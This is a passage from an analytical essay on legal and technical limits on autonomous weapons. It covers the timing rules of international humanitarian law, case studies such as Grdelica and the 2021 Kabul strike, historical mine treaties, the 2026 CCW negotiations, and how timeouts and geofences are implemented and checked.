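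The box is only as reliable as that identification. If one of five vehicles in the search area is a civilian lorry that has joined the column, and two submunitions each pick a vehicle at random, there is a 36% chance that at least one hits the lorry. The box also goes out of date quickly, because the observer chose the trucks, not the road. At 50 kilometres an hour, the convoy moves 1.25 kilometres during a 90-second flight, and the original box then contains whatever traffic was behind it. For the box to contain the trucks when the submunitions arrive, the crew has to aim where the convoy will be or wait until it stops.

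A city block 100 metres square is less than a third the size of BONUS's search area. If an observer sees an armoured vehicle turn into a block where 20 cars are parked, and draws a box around the block, the crew can't confine the search to that box. The search area depends on the height at which the scan starts and the angle of the sensor. If the neighbouring blocks are just as full, the sensor will sweep over about 64 cars. Even if it has a 99% chance of correctly rejecting each car, the chance that it rejects them all is only 53%. To match the 94% figure for quiet countryside with no filtering, it would have to reject 999 cars in every thousand.

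So a limit on the size of the area would not separate these cases, since the block is a small area and a convoy can need a long one. The CCW chair's distinction between an identified formation and a category separates them better. Ten trucks that an observer has followed are a formation, while "any armoured vehicle in this block" is a category, even if the block contains only one. IHL also restricts attacks that treat separate military targets in a town as if they were one, so a commander can't turn separate targets into a formation just by drawing a line around them.

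## Whether the target is still lawful when the weapon arrives

A target can stop being lawful before the weapon arrives, even if the weapon hits what the crew chose. For example, an observer may follow the same ten trucks all morning, but if the drivers unload the ammunition and take on refugees before the shells land, the trucks may no longer be a lawful target. This differs from hitting a civilian truck that joined the column after the crew chose its target.

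The target may have lost its military role, like these trucks, or it may have kept that role while civilians gathered around it, so that an attack would cause them excessive harm.

### What the law requires between launch and impact

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I. The United States is not a party, but the ICRC regards equivalent rules as customary law, which binds every state.

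Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A truck that is a lawful target at noon can therefore be a civilian object by two o'clock. For autonomous weapons, the ICRC takes the relevant time to be the moment of the strike, so a person must judge in advance whether the truck will be a lawful target at that moment.

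A strike on a target that has lost its status doesn't necessarily break the law. Commanders have to decide on the information reasonably available to them, and the rule on excessive harm concerns the harm they could expect. If a bus appears unforeseeably, the strike may do terrible harm without anyone having broken the law. But a longer delay makes more things foreseeable. Buses stop at fuel stations all day, so a crew that fires a missile 40 minutes before impact can't treat a bus's arrival as unforeseeable.

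Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must cancel or suspend an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't lawful or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A crew that isn't watching won't notice either problem. According to a 2021 study by Boulanin and colleagues, some states and experts infer from this duty that people must supervise an autonomous weapon and be able to stop it. Others object that this reading could outlaw "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody can recall after launch, and argue that the law requires only feasible precautions.

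The ICRC replies that choosing a weapon nobody can stop does not excuse the attacker from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If the crew could have hit the truck with a bomb that can be steered away after release, the law may require them to use it. This approach seems better than banning missiles that can't be recalled or permitting them in general, because the same missile might be acceptable against a remote bunker but not against a truck approaching a village.

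Even when people are watching, they may take time to act on a doubt. On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft attacked vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo during the air campaign against Yugoslavia, killing about 70 to 75 people. A committee reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In its reconstruction, a pilot saw what looked like a military convoy at about 10:30, bombed it at about 11:10, passed on the coordinates and left to refuel. Other aircraft continued the attacks. The first aircraft then returned and appears to have dropped three more bombs between 12:35 and 12:45. At about 12:40 somebody expressed doubt because Serb convoys weren't usually so large, but the order to suspend the attacks seems to have come only at around 13:00.

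The committee recommended no investigation, partly because the attack stopped as soon as the crews knew that civilians were present. But in the committee's timeline, the suspension came about 20 minutes after the first recorded doubt. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that an object normally used for civilian purposes is civilian. That suggests they shouldn't wait to pause until they are certain of a mistake.

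Article 51(5)(a) matters when a weapon makes several strikes. It prohibits bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town, or a similar concentration of civilians, as a single objective. If three tanks are in different streets, a commander can't treat the whole district as the target. Boulanin and colleagues ask whether this also prevents an autonomous weapon from attacking several separate targets in one mission without new authorisation. States hadn't settled that question, and the answer depends largely on how broadly they define a single objective, since an air-defence system with four radars might count as one objective or four.

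### When the attack begins

These rules mostly apply to "attacks", which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The definition doesn't specify when an attack begins or ends. This hardly matters for a rifle shot, but with a weapon that searches for hours, the attack could begin when someone activates it, when it reaches its search area or when it selects a target.

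The ICRC considers each strike on a particular person or object a separate attack, and holds that all these attacks begin at activation, when the weapon becomes able to select and engage targets without a person. Its main argument is that people have to make the legal judgements and may have no later chance to make them. It also relies on the CCW's rules on landmines, which treat placing a mine, rather than its later explosion, as the act that can be indiscriminate. Boulanin and colleagues likewise consider activation the closest equivalent to placing a mine, with a possible exception for weapons activated before they reach their search area.

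They also describe another approach, in which an attack begins when it directly endangers a person or object. That could be when the weapon selects a target, when it identifies a possible one, or when it starts comparing everything in the area with its target profile. The United States argued in 2019 that firing a weapon once might be only part of an attack, and that merely activating one might not be an attack.

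Suppose an officer launches a loitering weapon at 12:00 that needs no further human action. It reaches its search area at 13:00, destroys one radar at 13:20 and another at 14:30, and stops searching at 15:00.

| If the attack begins at | A person must judge it at | Delay before first strike | Delay before second strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 12:00 | 80 min | 150 min |
| Arrival in the search area | 13:00 | 20 min | 90 min |
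| Selection of each target | 13:20 and 14:30 | almost none | almost none |

The ICRC wants strict limits, but its answer allows the longest delays. The officer must then be able to judge at noon every strike that the weapon could make until 15:00. If the officer can't reasonably foresee the traffic around the radars for that long, the search has to be shorter.

An autonomous weapon selects targets without a person, so starting the attack at target selection does not ensure that a person judges fresh facts, although this answer appears stricter. Someone could watch and approve each strike, but that would be a different way of using the weapon. Otherwise, either the software's match counts as the legal judgement or the officer's noon judgement still counts. If the noon judgement counts however old it is, this answer sets no limit on delay. The middle answer has a similar weakness, because the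 20 minutes matter only if somebody looks at the area again at 13:00 and can still stop the weapon.

If the whole operation counts as one attack, the officer could make one judgement at noon, weighing the combined value of both radars against the combined civilian harm. The delays would stay the same. Several states, including Britain, France and Germany, hold that attackers should assess military advantage for an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for coordinated strikes, provided the attack is a finite event with defined limits. Without such limits, a commander could keep one judgement valid by extending the operation.

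The end of an attack matters for the same reason. Under the endangerment approach, an attack could end when the weapon stops searching, runs out of munitions or destroys itself. If an operator pauses a search at 13:30 and resumes it at 14:00, the second search could be a new attack or a continuation of the first. Boulanin and colleagues point out that a new attack presumably needs a new legal assessment, while a resumed one may not. A cautious rule would require a fresh assessment after any pause long enough for the surroundings to change, whether the attack is classed as new or resumed.

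Some duties begin before any attack does, which limits how much the dispute matters. The rules on precautions apply to people who plan or decide on an attack, and the duty of constant care covers military operations more widely. An officer who launches the weapon at noon therefore can't ignore civilians until the weapon selects a radar.

Boulanin and colleagues found that states generally agreed that limits on area can make a weapon more predictable, but had said little about how far it may travel during one attack. The dominant view on timing was that a judgement has to be made closer to the strike when the surroundings are changeable or civilians are likely to be there. The chair of the CCW expert group summed up the discussions in 2020 by saying that human control had to be "reasonably temporally proximate" to an attack. That would rule out relying on a week-old picture of a market square,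 but it doesn't settle whether the judgement can be made fifty minutes before the strike or only five.

### A tank and a requisitioned bus

How long a judgement stays valid also depends on why the target is lawful. Under Article 52, an object can contribute to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank contributes by its nature, and a hill may contribute by its location. A bridge that enemy troops are about to cross may contribute by its purpose, meaning its intended future use. A bus that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front contributes by its use.

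The bus, like the utility trucks that worry the ICRC, is a lawful target only while soldiers are using it. Targets that are lawful by purpose are even harder to assess, because an attacker has to judge how the enemy intends to use them.

A model like the one used for tracker swaps shows how different the clocks can be. Suppose an object's military status lasts for an average time $m$ after the crew last checks it, and is equally likely to end at any moment. The chance that it is still a lawful target after a time $t$ is then

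$$P(t) = e^{-t/m}.$$

In this table, the average is two hours for the bus and 30 days for the tank. Both figures are invented.

| Time since the last check | Bus still in military use | Tank still a military objective |
|---|---|---|
| 6 min | 95% | almost 100% |
| 40 min | 72% | 99.9% |
| 2.5 h | 29% | 99.7% |

If the crew wanted to be 95% sure, it would have about six minutes for the bus and 37 hours for the tank. IHL doesn't set a percentage, so these times illustrate the difference and aren't legal limits.

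Good intelligence could improve the figures for the bus. If an observer sees soldiers board at a barracks and knows they face a 40-minute drive, the crew can be fairly sure that the soldiers will still be aboard for the first half-hour. The risk rises sharply near the end of the journey, when the soldiers get off and civilians may get on. A missile with a perfect lock would still follow the bus, and its camera might not show who was inside. For this kind of target, a new report on the passengers is much more useful than a new position every 30 seconds.

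The ammunition truck is probably military by nature if it is a purpose-built army vehicle, but military by use if it is a farm lorry that soldiers borrowed that morning. This classification could change the permissible delay even if the missile's sensors couldn't distinguish the two vehicles.

Even a tank's status can change. Destroying a burnt-out tank may offer no advantage, and the attacker's own side may have captured an intact one. More often, the tank drives somewhere else. The crew can tell from its nature that it is military, but not whether it has stopped outside a hospital. The 37 hours therefore apply only to the tank's status, and the crew's judgement about nearby civilians may be out of date within seconds.

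### The train at Grdelica

On 12 April 1999, at about 11:40, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. NATO said the bridge was on a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. A five-carriage passenger train reached the bridge while the first bomb was in flight. The bomb cut the second carriage in half. The person controlling the weapon then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and it also hit part of the train. At least ten people died.

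General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said the pilot had launched the weapon from many miles away and was watching the bridge on a screen about five inches in size. Clark said the train appeared with less than a second to go, too late for the pilot to divert the bomb. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who wrote a technical report on NATO's video, argued that the crew had considerably more time. The ICTY committee concluded that, even on Wenz's estimate, the crew probably had less than seven or eight seconds.

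The committee considered the bridge a legitimate target and found that NATO had not deliberately targeted the train. It saw too little basis to investigate the first bomb. Its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in dropping the second, but they agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate. (They were applying criteria for opening a criminal investigation, so this was not a ruling that the attack was lawful.)

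A time limit would probably not have prevented the first strike. The bridge hadn't moved or changed status, and the pilot was looking at live pictures. Suppose the train was travelling at 80 kilometres an hour and the screen showed 200 metres of track on each side of the bridge. The weapon's flight would have had to last less than nine seconds to ensure that any train able to reach the bridge by impact was already visible at launch. A weapon launched from ten miles away would need an average speed of about 1.8 kilometres per second. It would have been more useful to have information about the railway beyond the screen, or to attack when no passenger train was due, if NATO could have found out when that was.

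The crew knew about the train by the time of the second bomb. Clark said the pilot "circled back around", while teaching slides in the Australian Civil-Military Centre's *Grdelica train bombing* (2024) place the second strike "momentarily after" the first. Either way, the crew made a fresh decision and chose a new aim point because the bridge was still standing, so the problem was not old information. Amnesty International's *“Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings* (2000) criticised NATO for not halting the attack once it was clear that the first bomb had hit civilians.

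That criticism seems justified. The crew needed to consider the passengers before dropping the second bomb if it was a new attack, and the duty to suspend applied if it was part of the same one. Clark said that smoke and cloud hid the bridge as the second bomb approached, and that the train had slid forward. But a crew that knows a passenger train is on or beside a 50-metre bridge has a reason to wait until it can see where the train is. A limit on flight time would not have forced the crew to wait, whereas a limit on the time since the last *clear view* might have, at least if the smoke was already there when the crew launched the bomb.

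### The white car in Kabul

The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 followed a much longer observation. Three days earlier, a bombing at the airport had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans, and American forces expected another attack, possibly using a white Toyota Corolla. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, said at a briefing that a white Corolla arrived at 8:52 in the morning at a compound that his forces associated with Islamic State's Afghan branch (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Drones followed the car all day. At 16:51 it backed into another compound, about three kilometres from the airport, and at 16:53 a Hellfire missile hit it.

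The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and the supposed explosives in the boot were probably water containers. McKenzie's forces had selected the wrong car at the start and followed it for eight hours. He confirmed that they had not confused two cars during the day.

The missile hit the chosen car, but the reasons for choosing it had been false from the start. If a designation lasts as long as the weapon follows the same object, this one lasted until impact. That fairly describes what the crew controlled, but it doesn't make the car a lawful target. A limit on latency would have changed nothing, because people were watching the car almost continuously.

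The U.S. military's inquiry attributed the error to how the team interpreted what it saw. *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), the U.S. Department of Defense's summary of the inquiry, found no violation of the law of war. It did find mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, which is the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief. Watching for eight hours gave the team more chances to notice its error, but it also meant the team saw more ordinary errands that it could misread.

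A rule that made the designation lapse every hour would have required eight renewals between the first sighting and the strike. The rule might have made little difference if the same team had renewed the designation each time, but someone who hadn't spent the day watching the car might have asked why a man loading containers was a threat. The inquiry recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, though its summary doesn't mention an expiry time.

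A short *minimum* wait might have helped more than a maximum. According to CBS News, video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody noticed at the time. KTVZ's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* reports that the evidence was not visible to the strike team during the operation. A few more minutes of looking might have been enough if the team missed the child, but if its picture was too poor, it needed a better one. Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand, in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*, cite three sources who said that the CIA warned of civilians, possibly including children in the car, just after the launch, when it was too late.

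Waiting was risky because the team thought the car was carrying a bomb. McKenzie said the car could have reached the airport's edge "in a matter of moments", and that the team struck while it was stationary partly to protect civilians. At 50 kilometres an hour, the drive would have taken about three and a half minutes. The team could probably have watched the parked car for another two minutes and still had time to react if it set off. With that delay, the CIA's warning would have arrived before the launch.

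## Whether the limit should be a number or a standard

Nobody could have known before the Kabul strike that two more minutes of watching was the right figure. Treaty drafters face that difficulty for every weapon and place at once. They can set a number, such as a maximum search of 20 minutes, or a standard, such as a search that lasts no longer than the commander's information stays reliable. Road law uses both, so a driver who keeps to the speed limit can still commit an offence by driving too fast for the fog.

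### An hour for a drifting mine

Weapons treaties have contained time limits for more than a century. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid sea mines, and some drifted into waters that fishermen and traders used. China had stayed neutral, but its delegates told the 1907 Hague peace conference that mines had killed 500 to 600 of their countrymen.

The conference's eighth convention covers automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. In the text published by the US State Department, an unanchored mine must become harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid it "ceases to control" it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo as soon as it misses its target.

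The one-hour limit seems to have been a compromise. Britain wanted to ban unanchored mines completely, while other navies wanted to drop them in the path of a pursuing ship, where a mine is useful only for minutes. In a current of two knots, a mine drifts 3.7 kilometres in an hour and about 620 in a week. The limit therefore protected ships far from the battle much more than ships close to it.

The torpedo rule contains no number, yet it is hardly vague, because an event ends the weapon's permission to explode. It resembles the rule that a missile must break off when it loses its lock. (Modern torpedoes that turn round for a second attempt make it less obvious when one has missed.)

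There is little evidence about how well navies kept to the one-hour limit. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a study of the treaty's history, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. One reason is that it binds the parties to a war only if all of them have joined it, and Russia never did. The study concludes that the convention still influenced customary law. Iraqi mines nevertheless drifted around the Gulf in 1991.

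The convention's one-hour limit has held up quite well, although people often object that numbers in treaties go out of date. Its description of the weapon is what became outdated, because it covers only contact mines and so effectively excludes modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism, noise or pressure. The drafters had expected to revise the convention, giving it an initial term of seven years and promising to reopen the question before that term ended. It entered into force on 26 January 1910, according to the National Security Archive's *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), so the term ran out in the middle of the First World War.

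### Thirty days for a scattered one

The CCW's own rules on landmines, in Amended Protocol II (adopted in 1996), set more elaborate figures for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of the mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, typically a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup has to work only 99% of the time, since 1% of 10% is one in 1,000.

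If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may survive the first month, and up to ten may still work after four. The figures protect people who return to their fields once the fighting has moved on, but not someone who walks through the minefield on the second day. The protocol deals with that danger through separate rules on warnings and precautions.

The figures were based at least as much on existing technology as on any judgement about how long civilians should be at risk. American scatterable mines already had timers of 15 days or less and batteries that were supposed to run out within about four months, so the United States could accept the limits easily. States with large stocks of older mines could delay compliance for up to nine years after the protocol took effect, and China and Pakistan were among those that did.

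It is harder to tell whether mines meet the required figures. US government auditors reported in 2002 that clearance teams in Kuwait had found far more failed self-destructing American mines than expected from the Pentagon's stated failure rate. Armies had laid those mines in 1991, before the protocol existed, but the finding suggests that mines may fail more often in a desert than in tests.

For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the same protocol uses a standard. It requires, only "to the extent feasible", a self-destruction or neutralisation mechanism and a backup designed to stop the mine working when it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was laid. This standard fits the circumstances better than a fixed 30-day limit does, but the army that laid the mines decides what their purpose was and when it ended. In 2006 CCW states tried and failed to agree on stricter rules for anti-vehicle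 mines, including fixed lifetimes.

Both treaties set their numerical limits mainly for unsupervised weapons. The Hague Convention's one-hour limit starts when control ends. Under Amended Protocol II, anti-personnel mines laid by hand need no timer if they are in a marked and fenced area that soldiers monitor. These precedents therefore support a cap on how long a weapon may stay dangerous after people stop supervising it, but not really a cap on every search. The narrower cap is probably easier to defend.

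They also suggest that a precise and even achievable number can still leave most governments dissatisfied. Within two years of adopting the 30-day rule, most states had moved on to banning anti-personnel mines altogether.

### Which limits survived the drafting of 2026

For autonomous weapons, states have so far worked only with standards. The CCW expert group's 2023 report said that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 went into more detail. It said that states "should" take measures that included:

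- limiting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements"
- confining the weapon to "a defined perimeter" and to military objects
- ensuring that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself, or both
- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without a person.

None of these measures includes a number. The limits on duration and scope are meant to ensure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, so how strict they are depends on what that requires. A perimeter doesn't set a maximum area either, since it can enclose a whole province.

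UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a new version of the draft from 5 June 2026, a draft report from 7 July and a revision from 3 September, the day before the group adopted its report. The June version contained the exclusion for weapons when people determine the specific target or group of targets. The exclusion left the wording of the limits unchanged, but limits such as the one on duration no longer applied to those weapons.

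By July the restriction to military objects was gone. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to restore it as a rule that they may use these weapons only against military objectives by nature. The ICRC was otherwise fairly content with the July measures on human control, and warned states not to make them less detailed.

On 1 September the draft still listed restrictions on time, space and the number of engagements. Two days later the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the revision. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, he said that what appears to be the passage on these limits was "in essence, in line with the language of the 2023 report", with clarification to make it operational. He also replaced words such as "substantially" with "material", because he thought the old terms were unhelpfully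 ambiguous. The experts were evidently still debating the wording and were far from choosing a specific limit, such as 20 or 40 minutes.

If the passage kept that form overnight, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, the report adopted on 4 September, still includes the limits on target types, duration and geographical scope. The limit on the number of engagements is less certain, because the 2023 wording doesn't list it separately. The report almost certainly omits the restriction to military objects, since the chair didn't mention restoring it when he summarized his changes. The defined perimeter was in the same sentence as that restriction in December, so it may be missing too.

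The chair also deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring weapons that can't comply with IHL. Some delegations rejected "shall" there because it sounds like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have. A time limit would raise the same problem. The United States wanted the text to state existing legal principles accurately and to clearly mark anything else. No existing rule of IHL sets a maximum search time, so a figure would be new, and states would have to want to add it.

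Delegations disagreed about how much they had achieved. At a preparatory meeting the following week (*Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic United Nations transcript), the chair called the agreed elements "a monumental result". Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considers the adopted text a sufficient basis for negotiations, although it doesn't reflect all the progress made. More than 70 states had already supported using the draft elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

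### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Review Conference in November had to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a legally binding protocol, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

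The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia held that IHL already governs these weapons, and as of September it had seen no convincing arguments for additional restrictions. *AI arms safety* (2026), a report by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, also names Israel as an opponent of a stronger outcome.

CCW states decide by consensus, so the majority had to keep making concessions. Løvold describes how the wording changed. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Friday afternoon, 20 November, delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. At about two the next morning, the draft said states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions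 and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument. JURIST reports that states will decide only after the drafting whether it will be binding. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. For limits on time and area, the lost reference to restrictions may matter as much as the lost verb. A maximum search time is a restriction, and its supporters can no longer cite a mandate that calls for restrictions, although the outcome doesn't rule out such a limit.

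### The case for a figure

Even if the law says only that a weapon must not search for too long, someone has to set its timer to a specific number of minutes, such as 25. So the dispute is mostly about who chooses the number, when they choose it, and whether anyone else can see it.

Supporters of fixed figures would rather have diplomats set the limit calmly in advance than leave it to an officer who wants to destroy a target before dark. A figure also gives engineers a clear specification, and lets a junior officer refuse a longer search without arguing about what is reasonable. Outsiders could in principle check whether it was followed. A figure is also harder to reinterpret than a standard. The commander who accepted a 30% chance of meeting an unforeseen object could defend that choice under a standard, but could not claim that a 20-minute maximum allowed a six-hour search.

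Neither the December draft nor the proposals by the ICRC and Article 36 set a numerical limit on time, distance or area. Article 36 would ban only certain kinds of weapon outright, such as those that target people.

### The case against it

PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, holds that people base judgements of proportionality on values and the particular situation "rather than on numbers or technical indicators". That is right about proportionality, but it doesn't rule out a time limit, which could set how long a judgement remains usable without replacing the judgement itself.

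A more serious difficulty is that the same numerical limit would carry very different risks in open sea and in a market town. If a treaty allowed a weapon to search one square kilometre for ten minutes, then at the invented rates used earlier, the weapon would have about a one in 60,000 chance of meeting an unforeseen object at sea and a 96% chance in the town.

Armies could also comply with a numerical limit and still defeat its purpose. If each weapon may search for 30 minutes, a commander can send ten of them one after another and have the same district searched for five hours without any weapon exceeding its limit. To prevent this, the treaty would have to apply the limit to the attack or to the place, which brings back the argument about where one attack ends and the next begins. The cluster munitions treaty has a similar weakness, because its limit on the number of submunitions does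 not restrict how many shells a battery can fire.

People can also treat a maximum as permission. An officer who would have stopped after five minutes may feel safe using all 20, and may say afterwards that the law allowed it. The treaty could state that keeping within the limit is no defence, as road law does for speed limits, but people under pressure tend to remember a figure better than the qualification that follows it.

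A number is also hard to revise. Any one CCW state can block a change, so a figure agreed in 2028 might still apply in 2060. By then, better sensors could mean that it forbids safe attacks, or better decoys could mean that it permits dangerous ones. Standards adapt more easily and are also easier to agree on. States can all accept "limited duration" because each can take it to mean the duration it already uses. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) credit "meaningful human control" with a "constructive ambiguity" that has helped states talk to one another, though they think the phrase now needs more precise content.

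CNA (2018), an American research organisation, argued that the CCW should concentrate less on process, including human control, and more on the outcome, meaning fewer inadvertent engagements. A treaty could set a numerical limit on outcomes too, for example by requiring that no more than one strike in 1,000 hit an object that nobody had designated. Amended Protocol II does something similar with its failure rates. A weapon with an excellent sensor could then be allowed to search for longer, and better technology wouldn't make the rule obsolete.

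But a failure rate depends on the test environment. A missile that passes on an empty range may fail in a village, as the results for crowded tracking videos suggest. An outcome rule would therefore have to specify the environment, and drafting that specification could be as contentious as agreeing on a time limit in minutes. The rule would also miss cases like Kabul, where the missile hit the target people had chosen.

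### Forms in between

The choice between one worldwide figure and no figure at all is a false one, and several arrangements lie between them.

One option is to set different limits for different types of target. The ICRC's restriction to military objectives by nature does this without a number. A reviewer can check whether the weapon's target profiles describe tanks or lorries. States that find the restriction too severe could allow longer searches for tanks than for requisitioned buses, whose status changes much faster. An attack on a tank in a town would still need a second limit to protect the people around it.

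That second limit could depend on how crowded the place is. The next table shows how long a weapon could search if its users accepted a 1% chance of it meeting an unforeseen object that would trigger it. The rates are again invented, and the calculation leaves out vehicles already present at the start.

| Place | Unforeseen objects per km² per hour | Longest search of 1 km² | Longest search of 10 km² |
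|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 0.0001 | 100 h | 10 h |
| Desert track | 0.01 | 1 h | 6 min |
| Farmland with roads | 0.5 | 72 s | 7 s |
| Market town | 20 | 1.8 s | 0.2 s |

This would limit area multiplied by time, so a commander could trade one for the other. The allowance is 100 square-kilometre-hours at sea and 0.0005 in the town. The allowances differ so much between rows that even rough categories would work better than a single maximum, and nobody would need to agree on whether the limit for farmland should be 60 seconds or 90.

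Somebody still has to assign each place to a category, and the obvious sources are poor. A census map doesn't show refugees on a road. The crew that fired the Harpoon off Hawaii was working in a closed area that officially had no other ships in it. A treaty could require the more crowded category whenever the evidence is old or conflicting, but that would make the classification a standard again.

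Another possibility is a default time, such as 20 minutes, which a commander could extend only by looking at the area again and recording a reason. A three-hour patrol would then need one approval and eight renewals. The default doesn't have to be right for every place, because it only forces somebody to reconsider. But renewing could become a habit, as it might have in Kabul. Requiring a second officer for every third renewal, say, would take some staff time but might catch more mistakes.

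Governments could also set their own ceilings for each type of weapon, which would need no consensus and would let each government revise its figures when the technology changes. This fits Russia's view that states should choose their own methods of control. The United States could add a ceiling to its requirement that engagements stay within the time and area the commander intends, without much rewriting. But a state might choose a limit as long as 12 hours, and rivals who feared being at a disadvantage might copy it. Governments would also have a military reason to keep the figures secret, since an enemy who knew that a drone stops searching after 40 minutes could switch off its radar until the search ended.

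The Hague hour suggests another form of limit, in which the clock starts only when people lose control. While a crew can see the area and stop the weapon, a standard would govern how long the search lasts. Once the link fails, a fixed limit of seconds or minutes would apply. This differs slightly from a default period that the crew must renew. If that period is 20 minutes and jamming begins at a random moment within it, the weapon carries on for ten minutes on average, and sometimes for nearly 20. A clock that starts at the loss of contact always allows the same amount of time, and engineers can make it much shorter without interrupting supervised flights.

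The figure would still have to vary. Forty seconds might be reasonable for the missile approaching the ammunition truck on an empty road, while an underwater vehicle in mid-ocean may routinely be out of contact for days. States would also need to say what counts as control, because an operator watching six screens has a working link to all six weapons but may not be looking at the one about to strike.

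## Whether anyone can check a timeout or a geofence

Any limit that states agree on ends up as a few numbers in a weapon's software. An army that gives its missile a 20-minute timeout and a geofence around six kilometres of road will want to be sure that both limits work, and its rivals will want to be sure that the army uses them. The army can check more easily, because it can read the code and fly as many tests as it can afford. Its rivals usually have only a photograph of the missile or a crater to go on, and neither shows how the timer was set.

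### How the two limits work

A timeout needs a clock, a starting event, a deadline check and an action. For example, if a crew activates a missile with a 20-minute limit at 14:00, the software stores a deadline of 14:20 and checks the clock against it several times a second. After 14:20, the missile stops searching, disarms its warhead or destroys itself.

Restarts, software freezes and false time signals threaten a timeout more than clock error, which is rarely a problem. A quartz clock with an error of 50 parts per million is off by about a fifth of a second after an hour. But if a power failure restarts the computer and the deadline was stored only in working memory, the missile may begin a fresh 20 minutes. If the timer shares a processor with the image-recognition software and that software freezes, nothing checks the deadline. An enemy transmitter may also feed a false time to a clock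 set by satellite. Engineers have standard fixes for these faults, such as a separate clock with its own battery and a circuit that stops the weapon if the regular deadline checks stop.

A geofence also needs a position. The software uses simple geometry to compare the weapon's estimated position with the boundary. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) describes the usual methods. For a circular fence, the software checks whether the distance to the centre is less than the radius. For a polygon, it draws a line through the position and counts the edges the line crosses on each side. If the count on each side is odd, the position is inside.

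The position estimate is the weakest part. If an enemy jams the satellite signal, the missile must work out its position from its own movements, and the error grows with time. At an invented rate of one metre per second, the error would reach 600 metres after ten minutes. False satellite signals are worse, because the missile may calculate a wrong position without detecting the error. The geofence example in *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026), written for an autonomous aircraft, takes the satellite receiver's position, speed and estimated accuracy as inputs. A receiver that has accepted a false signal could report all three with no indication that they are wrong.

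The weapon also has to act before it reaches the boundary. Balachandran, Narkawicz and colleagues, who work with NASA on drone safety, model how the interval between sensor readings and the uncertainty in position affect a geofence. A rough version of the margin is

$$m = e + vt + \frac{v^2}{a},$$

where $e$ is the position error, $v$ the speed, $t$ the longest delay between crossing a trigger line and starting to turn, and $a$ the sideways acceleration. The last term is the radius of the turn. With an error of 10 metres, a delay of 1.5 seconds and an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, a drone flying at 40 metres per second needs a margin of 230 metres. A missile flying at 200 metres per second needs about 4.3 kilometres, which would use up most of the crew's six kilometres of road.

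For a fast missile, it therefore makes more sense to apply the geofence to the *target's* position and reject any target outside the boundary. This adds another error, because the missile has to calculate that position from its own position and the direction of its sensor. At a range of two kilometres, a pointing error of half a degree shifts the calculated position by about 17 metres.

A missile may also be unable to stop safely when its time runs out. If the deadline passes two seconds before impact, the missile is 400 metres from the truck and can't turn far. Disarming the warhead would help, but the missile could still kill someone, as the Harpoon off Hawaii did without an explosive warhead. The designers have to decide whether the time limit applies to the start of the final approach or to the impact, and the crew has to know which one they chose.

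### Proofs that the boundary check is correct

Testing can't cover every position and every shape of fence, so NASA has used formal proof, in which a computer checks a mathematical argument that a program always meets its specification. PolyCARP is a NASA collection of algorithms that, among other things, decide whether a point is inside a polygon by counting how many times the polygon winds around the point. *Eliminating Unstable Tests in Floating-Point Programs* (2018) reports a proof of PolyCARP's core function in PVS, a proof-checking program.
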